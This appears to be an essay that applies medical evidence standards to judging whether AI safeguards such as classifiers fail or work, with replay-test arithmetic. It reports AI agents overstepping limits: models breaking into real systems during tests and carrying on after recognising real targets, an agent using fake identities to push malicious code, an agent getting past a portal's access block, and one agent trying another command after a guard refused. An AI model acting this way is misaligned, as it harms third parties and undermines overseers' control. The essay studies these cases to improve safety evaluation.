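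A developer could use the screening method by switching on a new classifier for a random part of its traffic. If 90 percent of traffic had the classifier and 47 percent of the confirmed dangerous answers came from that traffic, the classifier's efficacy would be about 90 percent. The assignment would have to be random, because attackers who could choose would go where the classifier was off, making it look more effective than it is. Few developers would leave a tenth of their users' requests about biological weapons unguarded, but they could use this method to compare a new classifier with an old one.

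A single failure can still be strong evidence about a rate if someone chose the attempt in advance. Suppose a developer claims that one attack in 10,000 gets through. An auditor draws a first attack at random from an agreed list, and it gets through. That result is 500 times as likely if the true rate is 5 percent as it is if the developer's claim is correct (a likelihood ratio of 0.05 ÷ 0.0001).

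An attacker who documents breaking a system for $50 refutes the claim that nobody can break it for less than $1,000. But claims about cost are usually about the typical attacker, and those are harder to refute with one report because its attacker may have been lucky. By FAR.AI's figures for Grok 4.5, about 6 percent of attackers who combined known techniques at random would find a universal jailbreak on the first try. A report from one of them would make the model look cheaper to break than it usually is.

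A successful attack can even support the claim that the safeguard makes misuse slower or harder. If someone needed two days to get past a classifier, and the same model answers at once with the classifier off, the report documents both a failure and a two-day delay.

### When a failure counts against the safeguard

The failures discussed so far are beyond dispute, but most reports leave open whether the safeguard failed at all. Vaccine researchers have had to define failure carefully. Poland, in *Influenza vaccine failure*, proposes using the term only when someone develops documented influenza after receiving a properly stored and administered vaccine. He notes that many supposed vaccine failures have other causes, such as bad storage. Heininger, Bachtiar and colleagues, in *The concept of vaccination failure*, use "vaccination failure" for any case of the disease in a vaccinated person,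 and divide the causes into failure of the vaccine itself and failure to vaccinate appropriately.

Adapted to AI, which none of them discusses, their definitions suggest five conditions that should hold before a failure counts against a particular safeguard:

1. The safeguard was on.
2. Its configuration was correct.
3. The developer meant it to cover this kind of case.
4. The output was truly harmful.
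5. Other people can reproduce the failure on a stated version of the system.

The conditions that the safeguard be on and correctly configured correspond to the distinction Heininger and colleagues draw. If a company forgets to switch on a classifier, critics can fairly say that the company's protection as a whole failed, but they cannot infer how well the classifier tells dangerous requests from harmless ones.

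Investigators can sometimes rule out a bad configuration without direct evidence. Researchers in Spain did so for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis, in *Failures of 13-Valent Conjugated Pneumococcal Vaccine in Age-Appropriately Vaccinated Children*. They verified the dates and number of doses, and a bad batch could not explain cases spread over four and a half years. They did not know how each clinic had stored its vaccine, but most of the failures involved one strain, serotype 3, and spoiled vaccine should have led to failures across a wider range of strains. Similarly, if a classifier misses one kind of request but catches everything else, a gap in its training is a more likely cause than someone leaving it off by accident.

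*Population structure, serotype distribution and antibiotic resistance of Streptococcus pneumoniae*, an Australian study, shows how much the number of vaccine failures depends on coverage. It includes 462 patients with invasive pneumococcal disease who had received at least one dose of a vaccine. All were infections in vaccinated people, but 239 of the patients had a strain that their vaccine did not target. Of the other 223, only 34 had received all three doses, and the researchers classified those 34 as vaccine failures.

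The strict count is right for judging the vaccine, but developers could abuse a similar rule for safeguards. The strains that a vaccine targets are public before anyone falls ill. A developer that has published no such list can decide after an embarrassing jailbreak that its classifier was never meant to stop it. Anthropic's explanation that the Amazon requests fell into a borderline area of its classifier's coverage may well be right, but outsiders could check it more easily against a dated, public description of that coverage.

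The harm also has to be confirmed, just as Poland requires documented influenza and not just a fever. An expert has to check that the answer is correct and gives real help, since a tester can mistake fluent nonsense for a success.

Reproducing a failure can take many attempts because a language model can respond differently to the same input. If an attack succeeds 5 percent of the time, ten replays will all fail in about 60 percent of cases. It takes 59 replays to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success. The attack may also fail on a later version of the system because the developer has fixed the weakness, even though the original report is still true.

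A single failure refutes a claim of zero failures even if no one reproduces it, and a sufficiently complete record could establish that it happened. Reproduction becomes essential when the record is poor, or when someone wants to claim that the safeguard has a lasting weakness.

### Anecdotes that need no further study

Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, argue that a report of a single case of harm from a drug can be so convincing that it needs no formal study to verify it. They describe four types of such evidence.

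One sign that a drug caused harm is a deposit of the drug in the body. Some patients who take triamterene, a drug that increases urine production, develop urinary stones made wholly or mostly of triamterene. Those stones could not have formed without the drug. Another sign is an injury whose location or pattern points to the drug, such as an ulcer where aspirin was applied inside the mouth, or tissue damage around a vein from which a cancer drug leaked.

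A test that recreates the reaction can also be definitive. In photopatch testing, a doctor applies the drug to the skin under ultraviolet light to see whether the combination causes an allergic reaction. The doctor also tests skin without the light, and skin with the same preparation without the drug. The last of the four types Aronson and Hauben describe is an infection in which the organism in the patient proves to be the same as the one in the product.

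They also warn that triamterene may be an "innocent bystander". If a stone contains only a little triamterene, the drug may have settled on a stone that was already forming for some other reason. Finding triamterene in a stone is therefore not enough to show that the drug caused it, because the proportion also matters.

Aronson and Hauben also distinguish causation from frequency. A single triamterene stone proves that the drug can form stones in a patient, but it does not show whether this happens to one patient in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand. They accept that researchers would still need independent data to quantify the risk. Similarly, one confirmed failure refutes the claim that a safeguard never fails, but it does not show whether the safeguard lowers the failure rate.

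Aronson and Hauben drew up their categories from experience and then searched the literature for examples, so the examples illustrate the categories but do not test them. It is also reasonable to ask how often experts would disagree when applying them. The argument for the clearest cases is still convincing, because establishing where the triamterene in a stone came from does not require a randomised trial.

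### What logs would prove the same for a safeguard

The obvious equivalent for AI would be a log, a record that the system writes automatically as it runs. But unlike a drug, which causes its side effect, a safeguard that fails lets through a harm that comes from the model and the person using it.

A harmful output bears no trace of the safeguard that failed to stop it. A kidney stone caused by triamterene contains the drug, and Aronson and Hauben count such a deposit as definitive only if the event would have been impossible without the drug. A dangerous answer is possible without a safeguard, and more likely. However alarming the answer is, it cannot by itself prove that a classifier failed, because the classifier may have been off. Proof also requires a log showing that the classifier had the chance to act and did not.

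The following pairing is an adaptation to AI and does not come from Aronson and Hauben:

| Definitive evidence against a drug | Nearest record for a safeguard |
|---|---|
| The drug is in the damaged tissue | A log entry in which the classifier received this exact text and passed it |
| The location or pattern of the injury points to the drug | A record of which component handled each step, from the request to the answer |
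| A test recreates the reaction | A replay test on the same version, with the safeguard on and off |
| The organism in the patient matches the one in the product | A word-for-word match between the published answer and the developer's stored copy, with the model version and time |

In the Fable 5 dispute, a match of that last kind would settle which model wrote the text in the screenshots, but not whether the text was dangerous.

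A safeguard can also be running during a failure without being involved in it. For example, a classifier may have been running normally on a different product and never received the request that produced the dangerous answer. If the log recorded only that the classifier was on, the classifier would appear to have failed. The log needs to include any decision the classifier made on that request.

Several safeguards can also fail at once. An attack may get past the model's refusal training, a classifier on the request and a classifier on the answer, any one of which could have stopped it. So the log should record each safeguard's decision, and a report that blames only the last safeguard is incomplete.

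The comparison with drugs works better for a safeguard's own side effects. When a classifier blocks a harmless request, the classifier itself causes the harm, and one log entry showing the request and the verdict proves that it happened. The stricter Fable 5 classifier, for example, wrongly blocks more legitimate programming work. A user could conclusively document one wrong block, but measuring how often this happens would require counting both blocked and unblocked requests.

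### Anthropic's tests, July 2026

In 2026, three organisations disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, had acted against real computer systems or people. All three cases are well documented but easy to misread as evidence about the safeguards on public models.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. Anthropic found the incidents in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

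The incidents are not evidence that the usual classifiers and monitoring fail, because those measures were absent. They also do not show that isolating a test environment is ineffective, because a misconfiguration had left this one open. In Heininger and colleagues' terms, the misconfiguration was a failure to vaccinate appropriately.

Safety training was in place, so the incidents are evidence about whether it works. It is debatable whether the training was meant to cover a model that mistakes a real target for part of an exercise. But in four runs Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company's system, and it did not stop for that reason in any of them. In two of the four, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. These runs refute the claim that Claude's safety training always makes it stop once it recognises a real target. They involve one model and one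 scenario, so they give little idea of how often Claude would carry on elsewhere.

Anthropic also wrote that the safeguards on its public models "would have blocked the behaviors identified". That may be true, but the company reported no test of it. It has both the transcripts and the classifiers, so it could run the classifiers on the transcripts and publish the result.

The newest of the three models stopped its attack after concluding that its target was real. Anthropic suggested that this might be a sign of improvement but cautioned that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. That caution is justified because the models faced different scenarios, and if exactly one of three equally good models stops, it will be the newest a third of the time by chance.

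### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that month. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

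AISI had switched off the developers' classifiers and allowed internet access to measure what the models could do. The incident therefore cannot show that the classifiers fail, because the agents' behaviour was equally likely whether the classifiers are excellent or useless (a likelihood ratio of 1). Scientific American also reported that the agents did not break out of the sandbox, the isolated environment that separated them from AISI's other systems, so this was not a sandbox failure either.

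The runs could still help in judging the classifiers, because they are the half of a replay test done with the classifiers off. The other half would be to run the same challenge with the classifiers on, in a closed network that only imitates the internet. In its 43 runs, Mythos 5 took 17 of the out-of-bounds actions. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. That leaves nine runs in which Mythos 5 acted out of bounds, or 21 percent of its total.

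Treating 21 percent as a stable rate would be a mistake, because the runs were not independent. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left behind. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task by permitted means, although agents overstepped in other runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI said it could not yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

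This one confirmed incident is enough to refute the assumption that alignment training always keeps an agent within the bounds of its task. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and explained that it had not been clear before the incident that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. It is still uncertain whether the agent knowingly deceived real people, because AISI found mixed evidence about how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario.

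### The Medicare statistics portal

In September 2026 the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes him as saying "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage". The agent had been researching public spending on medicine, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. When the portal blocked its access to certain information, the agent found a way in and reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI said these included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that its review had found no evidence of access to patient records.

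This happened on 18 June (19 June in Australia). The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of it in August and notified the government on 10 September. The model was unreleased and under evaluation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament, adds that the agent lacked the safeguards typical of public models.

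So the incident shows that a model without ChatGPT's safeguards can gain unauthorised access to a real system while working on a harmless task, even if nobody asks it to attack anything. It is not evidence about those safeguards. The public accounts do not specify which safeguards were missing, so we cannot tell from them whether the usual ones would have prevented the access.

The evidence that the portal's own access controls failed is much stronger. The controls were on, since the portal had turned the agent away, and they were meant to keep the public out of non-public files. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, confirmed the vulnerability with its own testers on 15 September. This independent confirmation, which the reports about AI safeguards mostly lack, refutes any claim that the portal reliably kept outsiders out.

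OpenAI's monitoring is harder to judge. Whatever monitoring the company had in June did not lead it to discover the access, which it found in a retrospective review almost two months later. Without knowing what the monitoring was supposed to detect, an outsider cannot tell whether it malfunctioned or never covered this kind of activity.

Official accounts of the incident also changed. In September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that the agent's dealings with three other Australian sites, including that of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, appeared "entirely normal". Information Age later reported that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute before it turned to the Medicare portal.

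OpenAI owns most of the records needed to resolve this. The company was using AI models to search around 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. At the Australian inquiry in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the Medicare breach might never have become known if the company had not emailed the agency.

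## When a single case can show that a safeguard works

Doctors accepted without a randomised trial that insulin helps people with diabetes and that pressure stops bleeding. Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007) collected treatments like these in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?* and tried to work out why the weaker evidence for them had been convincing. Their answer helps to decide whether one blocked attack can show that a safeguard works, though they discuss only medicine, so applying it to AI is an analogy.

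### Signal and noise

Glasziou and colleagues compare the change after a treatment, which they call the signal, with what the condition would probably have done anyway, which they call the noise. A sudden improvement means much more in a condition that never changes by itself than in one that comes and goes. Their measure is a ratio of two rates:

rate ratio = rate of improvement during treatment ÷ rate of improvement without treatment

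In their simplest example, a child came to a clinic with a plastic bead lodged high in one nostril. The mother closed the other nostril and blew into the child's mouth, and the bead came loose. This technique, the "mother's kiss", takes less than 10 seconds. If the bead had been stuck for two hours, it had stayed put through 720 earlier periods of 10 seconds. Dividing by a rate of zero is impossible, so Glasziou and colleagues count the zero as half an event, an adjustment they call a half correction:

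rate ratio = (1 ÷ 1) ÷ (0.5 ÷ 720) = 1,440

They also calculate how likely this timing would be by chance. If the bead was going to come out in one of 720 periods whatever anyone did, the chance of it coming out in the period of the kiss was 1 in 720.

Much of that strength comes from the two-hour wait. If the family had reached the clinic after 10 minutes, with the same bead and technique, the same calculation would give a ratio of 120 and a 1 in 60 chance of coincidence.

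A report on one child also can't show how often the technique fails. Glasziou and colleagues warn that doctors tend to report their successes, so a single report probably makes a treatment look better than it is. They found one case series, in which the technique worked for 15 of 19 children (79 percent), and considered that enough to recommend it without a randomised trial. The single case correctly identified the cause but suggested a success rate of 100 percent.

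Their next example is laser treatment of a port-wine stain, a birthmark that is stable after childhood. The effect takes about three months to appear. If a stain has not changed for 10 years (40 three-month periods) and then fades within three months of treatment, the rate ratio is 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 40), or 80. Anyone who doubted that the stain had faded could photograph it every three months and ask examiners who did not know the treatment date to pick the best picture.

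The last example is fundoplication, an operation for heartburn in which surgeons wrap part of the stomach around the oesophagus to stop acid rising. Heartburn fluctuates, so one patient's recovery would prove little. But in an early series of patients, 95 percent had abnormal test results before the operation and 5 percent afterwards, so the rate before was about 20 times the rate after.

Glasziou and colleagues use these examples to propose a rule of thumb that a treatment effect is very likely to be real if the rate ratio is above 10 and the probability of seeing such a difference by chance is below 0.01.

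| Example | Evidence | Rate ratio | Chance of coincidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bead in the nostril | One child | 1,440 | 1 in 720 |
| Port-wine stain | One patient | 80 | About 1 in 40 |
| Fundoplication | A series of patients | About 20 | Far below 1 in 100 |

The article gives no probability for the port-wine stain. The figure of 1 in 40 comes from applying the reasoning that Glasziou and colleagues used for the bead. With that figure, one patient meets their threshold for the ratio but not their threshold for probability. Two patients with the same history would meet both.

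The ratios are worth recalculating because the BMJ published a correction to the article. Those for the bead and the stain match the printed values. For fundoplication, the article gives 20, but 95 ÷ 5 is 19. The exact patient numbers give 22, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 9.8 to 49, so even the low end is close to the threshold.

The threshold of 10 is meant to guard against confounding, a hidden difference between treated and untreated patients that also affects the outcome. Simulations suggest that only implausibly strong confounding would produce ratios beyond 5 to 10. Smaller ratios are much less reliable evidence. Studies without randomisation misled doctors about hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene, where the ratios were only about 2. Glasziou and colleagues call the threshold a matter of judgment and ask for more research to test it.

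Passing the test shows only that a treatment beats no treatment. Glasziou and colleagues think fundoplication obviously works, but they would still want randomised trials to find out whether it works better than drugs. Similarly, a developer choosing between two good classifiers would need to compare them with each other.

### Why safeguards are a hard case

The test depends on predicting what would have happened without treatment, and Glasziou and colleagues rank conditions by how predictable they are:

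1. Stable, such as a port-wine stain or a lodged bead.
2. Progressive, such as a cataract.
3. Spontaneously remitting, such as a cold.
4. Fluctuating, such as eczema or depression.
5. Episodic, such as migraine or asthma.
6. Probabilistic, meaning a possible future event such as a stroke.

Safeguards belong at the bottom of this list because they exist to prevent events that may not happen even without them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an untreated patient has a 2 percent chance of a stroke this year and takes a drug that prevents every stroke if it works. The patient has no stroke. That was certain if the drug works and 98 percent likely if it does nothing, so the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.02. It would take 228 such patients, all free of strokes, before the probability of that result with a useless drug fell below 0.01. For the same reason, a month in which nobody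 is known to have misused a chatbot is weak evidence that its safeguard works.

A blocked attack looks more informative because somebody did try to cause harm, but many attacks would have failed anyway.

Sometimes the outcome without protection is close to certain. Semrau, Aidelsburger and Israel (2023), in *Common misunderstandings of evidence-based medicine*, argue that a randomised control group adds nothing when untreated patients would almost certainly die within a short time. Philipp (2026) describes a similar case in software in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*. He built a system in which AI agents write software and mathematical proofs, and automatic checks decide whether to accept the work. While tidying up, one agent tried to delete a leftover piece of the project. A guard refused, so the agent tried another command, which that guard did not cover. A separate permission classifier then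 stopped the agent.

A computer normally carries out a valid command unless something prevents it. So if the clean-up command was valid, the record of that one event is good evidence that the classifier stopped it from running. It is not evidence that the classifier prevented harm, because the clean-up was legitimate. The outcome of a request for help with a weapon is much less predictable, because without the classifier the model might have refused or given a confident but nonsensical answer.

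### Moving a case into the stable class

A replay test can remove much of the uncertainty about what would have happened without the safeguard, because testers can reset the software before every run. If an attack succeeds every time with the safeguard off, testers know the unprotected outcome about as surely as doctors know that an untreated port-wine stain won't fade.

Suppose a developer takes an attack that its classifier blocked and replays it 40 times. The attack succeeds in 20 of 20 runs with the classifier off and in 0 of 20 with it on. With the half correction,

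rate ratio = (20 ÷ 20) ÷ (0.5 ÷ 20) = 40

If the classifier made no difference and 20 of the 40 runs were going to succeed anyway, the chance that those 20 would be the runs without the classifier is about 1 in 138 billion. The result easily passes both parts of the rule.

Far fewer than 20 runs per side would have been enough. With six successes in six runs against none in six, the ratio is 12 and the chance of coincidence is 1 in 924. When the result is this one-sided, the ratio is always twice the number of runs per side, so the developer's figure of 40 mostly reflects the number of runs. A perfect classifier and one that misses this attack once in 200 tries would probably both score 40.

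Twenty blocked runs also do not show that the classifier always stops the attack. A classifier that missed the attack 10 percent of the time would still have a 12 percent chance of blocking all 20 runs.

A smaller ratio can also be convincing in a replay. Say the attack succeeds in 12 of 20 runs without the classifier and 3 of 20 with it. The ratio is only 4, but if the classifier had no effect, a gap at least that large in its favour would arise only about 0.4 percent of the time. Glasziou and colleagues set their threshold as high as 10 to rule out hidden differences between treated and untreated patients. In a well-run replay the safeguard is the only difference, so a ratio of 4 is good evidence that the classifier works against this attack, though not very well.

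### What can go wrong in a replay

This test assumes that the switch changes only the safeguard. If turning off a classifier also removes some of the model's instructions, the test measures both changes. The tester should mix runs with and without the classifier in random order, so that an unnoticed update halfway through affects both groups. Whoever judges the answers should not know which runs had the classifier on, like the examiners who looked at the photographs of the port-wine stain.

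Each of the 20 runs also needs to be a separate chance for the result to vary. Some systems always give the same output for the same input. Repeating the test on such a system shows that it is consistent, but 20 identical runs give no more information about the attack than one, and the figure of 1 in 138 billion would be meaningless. One run each way is enough for that exact input. To learn more, the tester has to vary the wording or the settings.

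Agents are harder to reset than chatbots because they change their surroundings. In the AI Security Institute's July incident, later agents reused accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left behind. A tester would have to restore the whole simulated network between runs, and nobody can make a real person forget that an agent contacted them.

Some safeguards are much easier to switch off than others. Testers can remove a classifier without changing the model. Refusal training changes the model itself, so the nearest comparator is a copy that never had the training, which may differ in other ways too. Account suspensions are the hardest to test this way. A suspended user may give up, open another account or go to a competitor, and the developer cannot rerun the case to see what the same person would have done without the suspension.

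When a model has several safeguards, removing them one at a time can make each look useless even if each one works. Suppose a model's refusal training and its classifier would each stop an attack alone. If the tester removes only one of them, the attack still fails, and the removed safeguard appears useless. Only a run with both off shows that the attack is dangerous. To find out what each safeguard adds, the tester has to try all four combinations.

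Long conversations are also harder to replay realistically, because a real attacker reacts to refusals. The attacker's later messages were written for a model that had gone along with the earlier ones, so they may no longer make sense once the classifier blocks something. The replay then tests the safeguard against an attacker who never changes course, who is probably easier to stop than one who does.

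### Rechallenge and trials in one patient

A replay test resembles rechallenge, in which doctors give a patient a drug again after stopping it to see whether the symptom goes away (dechallenge). Venning considered rechallenge the best basis for establishing that a drug caused a reaction. Aronson and Hauben agree that the first exposure (challenge), dechallenge and rechallenge can give extremely cogent evidence, for example when a reaction immediately follows an injection.

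With a safeguard the steps work in reverse, since removing it should allow the harm and restoring it should stop it, but repeating them is useful for the same reason. If an attack stops working on the day a developer turns on a classifier, some other change made that day could be the cause. But if the attack works again when the developer turns the classifier off, and fails again when they turn it back on, any other cause would have to start and stop at the same times as the classifier.

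Girard (1987), in *Conclusiveness of rechallenge in the interpretation of adverse drug reactions*, warns that people accept rechallenge as proof too readily. He separates the outcome of a rechallenge from the conclusion that the drug was the cause, and asks for clear definitions of both the outcome and the test conditions. The same separation is useful for replays. If an attack succeeds with the switch off, whether that outcome shows that the classifier had been stopping the attack depends on what else the switch did.

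A single return of a symptom can also be a coincidence, especially in a condition that comes and goes. *Charles Beasley's additional reply to Edward Shorter's comments* therefore recommends a blinded "N-of-1" trial. One patient takes the drug and a placebo several times each in random order, with a break after each period to let the effects wear off. Blinding matters because a patient who expects a symptom may report one.

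Suppose such a trial pairs each period on the drug with one on the placebo, and a coin toss decides the order within each pair. Suppose also that the symptom appears in exactly one period of each pair, always the one on the drug. If the drug is harmless, the chance of this is one half for each pair, or 1 in 128 for seven pairs, which is below 0.01. A patient would have to go through 14 periods and have an unpleasant symptom return seven times, and nobody would agree to that if the symptom were liver damage. The same test on a model takes 14 runs, and the main precaution is to keep the dangerous answers from leaking.

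Software also needs no time for effects to wear off, provided that the reset is complete. The model's ability to recognise a test takes the place of a patient's expectations, and the *International AI Safety Report* found that this ability is growing. If a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, attacks would fail in both halves of the replay, hiding the classifier's effect. Using the original conversation unchanged reduces that risk.

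Testers can also look for a dose-response relation, one of the signs of causation listed by the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill. Glasziou and colleagues applied Hill's list to their three examples and found a dose-response relation only for the laser treatment. Many classifiers produce a score and block anything above a chosen level, so a tester can make the classifier stricter in steps and see whether the attack succeeds less often at each step. A steady decline is hard to explain except as an effect of the classifier.

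Even a perfect trial in one patient does not show how a drug will affect others. Beasley points out that a drug may cause a reaction in some people even if a test shows that it did not cause one in a particular patient. For AI safeguards, the nearest equivalent of another patient is another model, another version of the same model or another attack. Whether a replay finds no effect from a classifier or a dramatic one, it therefore does not show how well the classifier works in general.

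### A repair tested before and after

Philipp's paper contains a before-and-after result. He wanted to know whether the checks in his system would catch work that only looked correct, so the AI agent coordinating the project wrote a catalogue of deliberate faults and ran them through the checks. One class consisted of vacuous tests, which cannot fail, such as a test that compares a file with itself. All seven faults in this class passed at first, and none passed after the project added a check for vacuous tests.

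The numbers add little here, even though the new check works by the rule of Glasziou and colleagues. With the half correction, the rate ratio is 14, and shuffling the labels "before" and "after" at random would produce so clean a split only once in 3,432 tries. But the system had no automatic check for vacuous tests before the repair, so nothing stopped the seven faults, and the new check looks for the same seven forms that the catalogue contained.

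Philipp says that the second run, which used the faults the repairs were written for, shows that the repairs stop those attacks but not that they stop the next variant. He adds that reviewers still have to spot tests that run normally but never reach the part of the program under attack. The result is useful even so, because repairs sometimes fail to fix the fault they were made for. The new check also raised no alarms on the project's existing code, so it did not get its score by rejecting everything.

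Another class of faults in the same paper, concerning the small trusted part of a program that prints the final verdict, shows how quickly a new variant can defeat a repair. The project first repaired the program against a change that an attacking agent had produced. An outside reviewer then devised two new variants that got past the repair. A broader repair stopped all three. Someone who had tested the first repair only against the original fault would have correctly reported a success, even though the next two attacks would have worked.

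Anthropic's figure of more than 99 percent for its retrained Fable 5 classifier also comes from a test against a technique the company already knew. A better test of a repair would use attacks from people who had not seen the repair and whom the developer had not told about the original fault. Such tests usually require a planned campaign.

Philipp also mentions that in two early readings, the testers looked for a checker's result in the wrong place, so the checker seemed to have reported success for a certificate it had rejected. Anyone running a replay should first test the measurement on one known success and one known failure to confirm that it distinguishes them.

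### Large effects usually shrink

Medicine has a long record of dramatic early results that later studies cut down. Pereira, Horwitz and Ioannidis (2012), in *Empirical Evaluation of Very Large Treatment Effects of Medical Interventions*, examined about 85,000 sets of trial results from 3,082 reviews. They looked for very large effects, which they defined as a statistically significant odds ratio of at least 5 for a benefit or a harm. (The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the odds ratio compares the odds in two groups.)

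In nearly 10 percent of the comparisons, the earliest trial found a very large effect. Adding other trials to the calculation shrank 90 percent of those effects and lowered the median odds ratio from 11.88 to 4.20. Of the very large effects that first appeared in a later trial, 98 percent shrank, and the median odds ratio fell from 10.02 to 2.60.

*Studies reporting 'very large' effects of new medical interventions frequently wrong*, a Stanford news article about the study (Williams, 2012), reports that the very large effect "disappeared" in more than 90 percent of cases. This is easy to misread, because an effect that is no longer very large can still be considerable. A median odds ratio of 4.20 would be a good result for most drugs.

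The effects seem to shrink mainly because the early trials recorded so few events, such as deaths or recoveries. Half of the earliest trials with very large effects recorded 18 or fewer. With numbers that small, a few lucky patients can make a modest effect look very large, and selecting trials for their very large effects picks out the ones where this happened.

These findings do not refute the rule of Glasziou and colleagues. An odds ratio overstates the change when the outcome is common. If half of untreated patients have a bad outcome, an odds ratio of 11.88 means that about 8 percent of treated patients have one, a rate ratio of 6.4. The study also covered only treatments that somebody had thought worth testing in a trial. Ioannidis accepts in Williams's article that some treatments with very large effects are never tested in one, such as resuscitating a person who collapses in the street.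 Removing a bead from a child's nose is presumably another example.

In *Very large treatment effects in randomised trials as an empirical marker*, Nagendran, Pereira and colleagues later examined more directly whether a very large effect in one trial makes further trials unnecessary. The team included Peter McCulloch, one of the four people who proposed the 2007 rule. They found 44 cases in which a large trial followed one with a relative risk of at least 5 or at most 0.2. The effect was smaller in the large trial in 43 of these cases, and 19 of the large trials showed no significant effect in the same direction. The researchers concluded that using very large effects as a sign to stop testing would be "neither practical nor useful".

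In their data, confirmation was more common when the original trial had a P value below 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference less than once in a thousand trials. The large trial confirmed the direction of the effect in 19 of these 21 cases. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 6 confirmations among the 23 trials with higher P values. The rule of Glasziou and colleagues accepts anything below 0.01, so these figures suggest that a limit of 0.001 would be safer.

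Recent trials show the same tendency. According to *The Impact of Study Size on COVID‐19 Treatment Outcomes*, odds ratios in small trials of COVID-19 treatments were about 15 percent more favourable than in large ones. The gap was wider, about 19 percent, for small trials published before the first large trial, when doctors had no better evidence.

### This attack, on this version

The hypothetical replay with 20 successes against none would easily pass the stricter limit. Further runs of the same attack on the same version might produce an occasional success, but they are very unlikely to show that the classifier had no effect. The figure of 40, however, should not be expected to hold as a description of the classifier.

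One reason is that the next attack may be different. When doctors first gave sulphonamides, an early class of antibacterial drugs, to women with a dangerous infection after childbirth (puerperal sepsis), far more survived than doctors expected from experience. Glasziou and colleagues note that the drugs had no such dramatic effect in other conditions, where doctors needed carefully controlled trials to tell a moderate benefit from none. Similarly, a classifier can stop one attack every time but do little to stop another on the same subject.

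Attackers also look for whatever the safeguard misses, whereas a bead stuck in a nostril doesn't adapt to the treatment. Antibiotics are the closest parallel in medicine. Glasziou and colleagues list streptomycin for tuberculous meningitis among treatments with dramatic effects, but the bacteria that cause tuberculosis can become resistant to it.

Suppose all attackers use an attack that always works without the classifier and never works with it. Then 30 percent of them switch to a new attack that always gets through. The classifier now lowers the success rate from 100 percent to 30 percent, a ratio of about 3.3. The classifier has not changed, and a replay of the old attack would still give a ratio of 40.

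Developers change their systems too, and a new version of the model or the classifier may handle an old attack differently. Philipp's project deals with this by keeping a permanent test for every gap it has closed. An AI developer could likewise keep a library of replays and run them all before each release. At 40 runs per attack, a library of 500 attacks would take 20,000 runs, which is few for a company whose model answers millions of requests.

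## Placebo-like conditions: when an inert safeguard or attack gets the credit

Replaying an attack with the safeguard off shows what the attack would have done without it. Most published reports don't include such a replay, and some would read the same if the safeguard did nothing. Doctors face a similar problem when a patient improves after taking an inert pill.

### What people call the placebo effect

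Patients can improve after an inert treatment for several reasons, though people often call any such improvement the placebo effect. Strictly, the term covers only improvement that comes from the patient's belief in the treatment, as when someone feels less pain because they expect relief. Other patients would have recovered without the treatment, as most people with a cold do. Patients may also have rested or started another treatment at the same time.

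Regression to the mean is harder to spot. Suppose everyone in a large group has an average blood pressure of 140, and each person's single readings vary around it with a standard deviation of 10. A clinic that treats everyone with a reading above 150 will select people whose readings average about 155. Their next readings will average 140 even if the treatment is a sugar pill, because the clinic selected them when their readings were unusually high.

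A trial needs three groups to separate the effect of belief from the effect of the drug and from recovery that would have happened anyway. Suppose 30 of 100 patients recover with no treatment, 40 of 100 with an inert pill, and 60 of 100 with the drug. Belief and the attention that comes with being treated account for 10 recoveries per hundred, and the drug's active ingredient accounts for another 20. Someone who saw only the inert-pill group might credit all 40 of its recoveries to the placebo effect, although 30 would have happened without the pill.

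A placebo-like condition for an AI safeguard is one in which an inert safeguard would have led to the same report. Attacks have placebo-like conditions too, because a technique can look like a successful jailbreak when the model would have complied with a plain request. In both cases, the likelihood ratio of the report is close to 1.

### Attacks that would have failed anyway

A model that would have refused a request without the safeguard is like a patient who would have recovered without treatment. Suppose the safeguard is a classifier, and an attack succeeds in 5 percent of runs with it off. The attack would fail 95 percent of the time with a useless classifier and every time with a perfect one. A single failed attack therefore favours a working classifier over a useless one by a likelihood ratio of at most 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05. An auditor who was 50 percent confident that the classifier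 works would become at most about 51 percent confident.

In general, if the attack succeeds with probability p when the safeguard is off, and n independent attempts all fail,

highest possible likelihood ratio = 1 ÷ (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate with the safeguard off | Highest ratio from one failed attack | Failed attacks needed for a ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 299 |
| 5% | 1.05 | 59 |
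| 50% | 2 | 5 |
| 86% | 7.1 | 2 |

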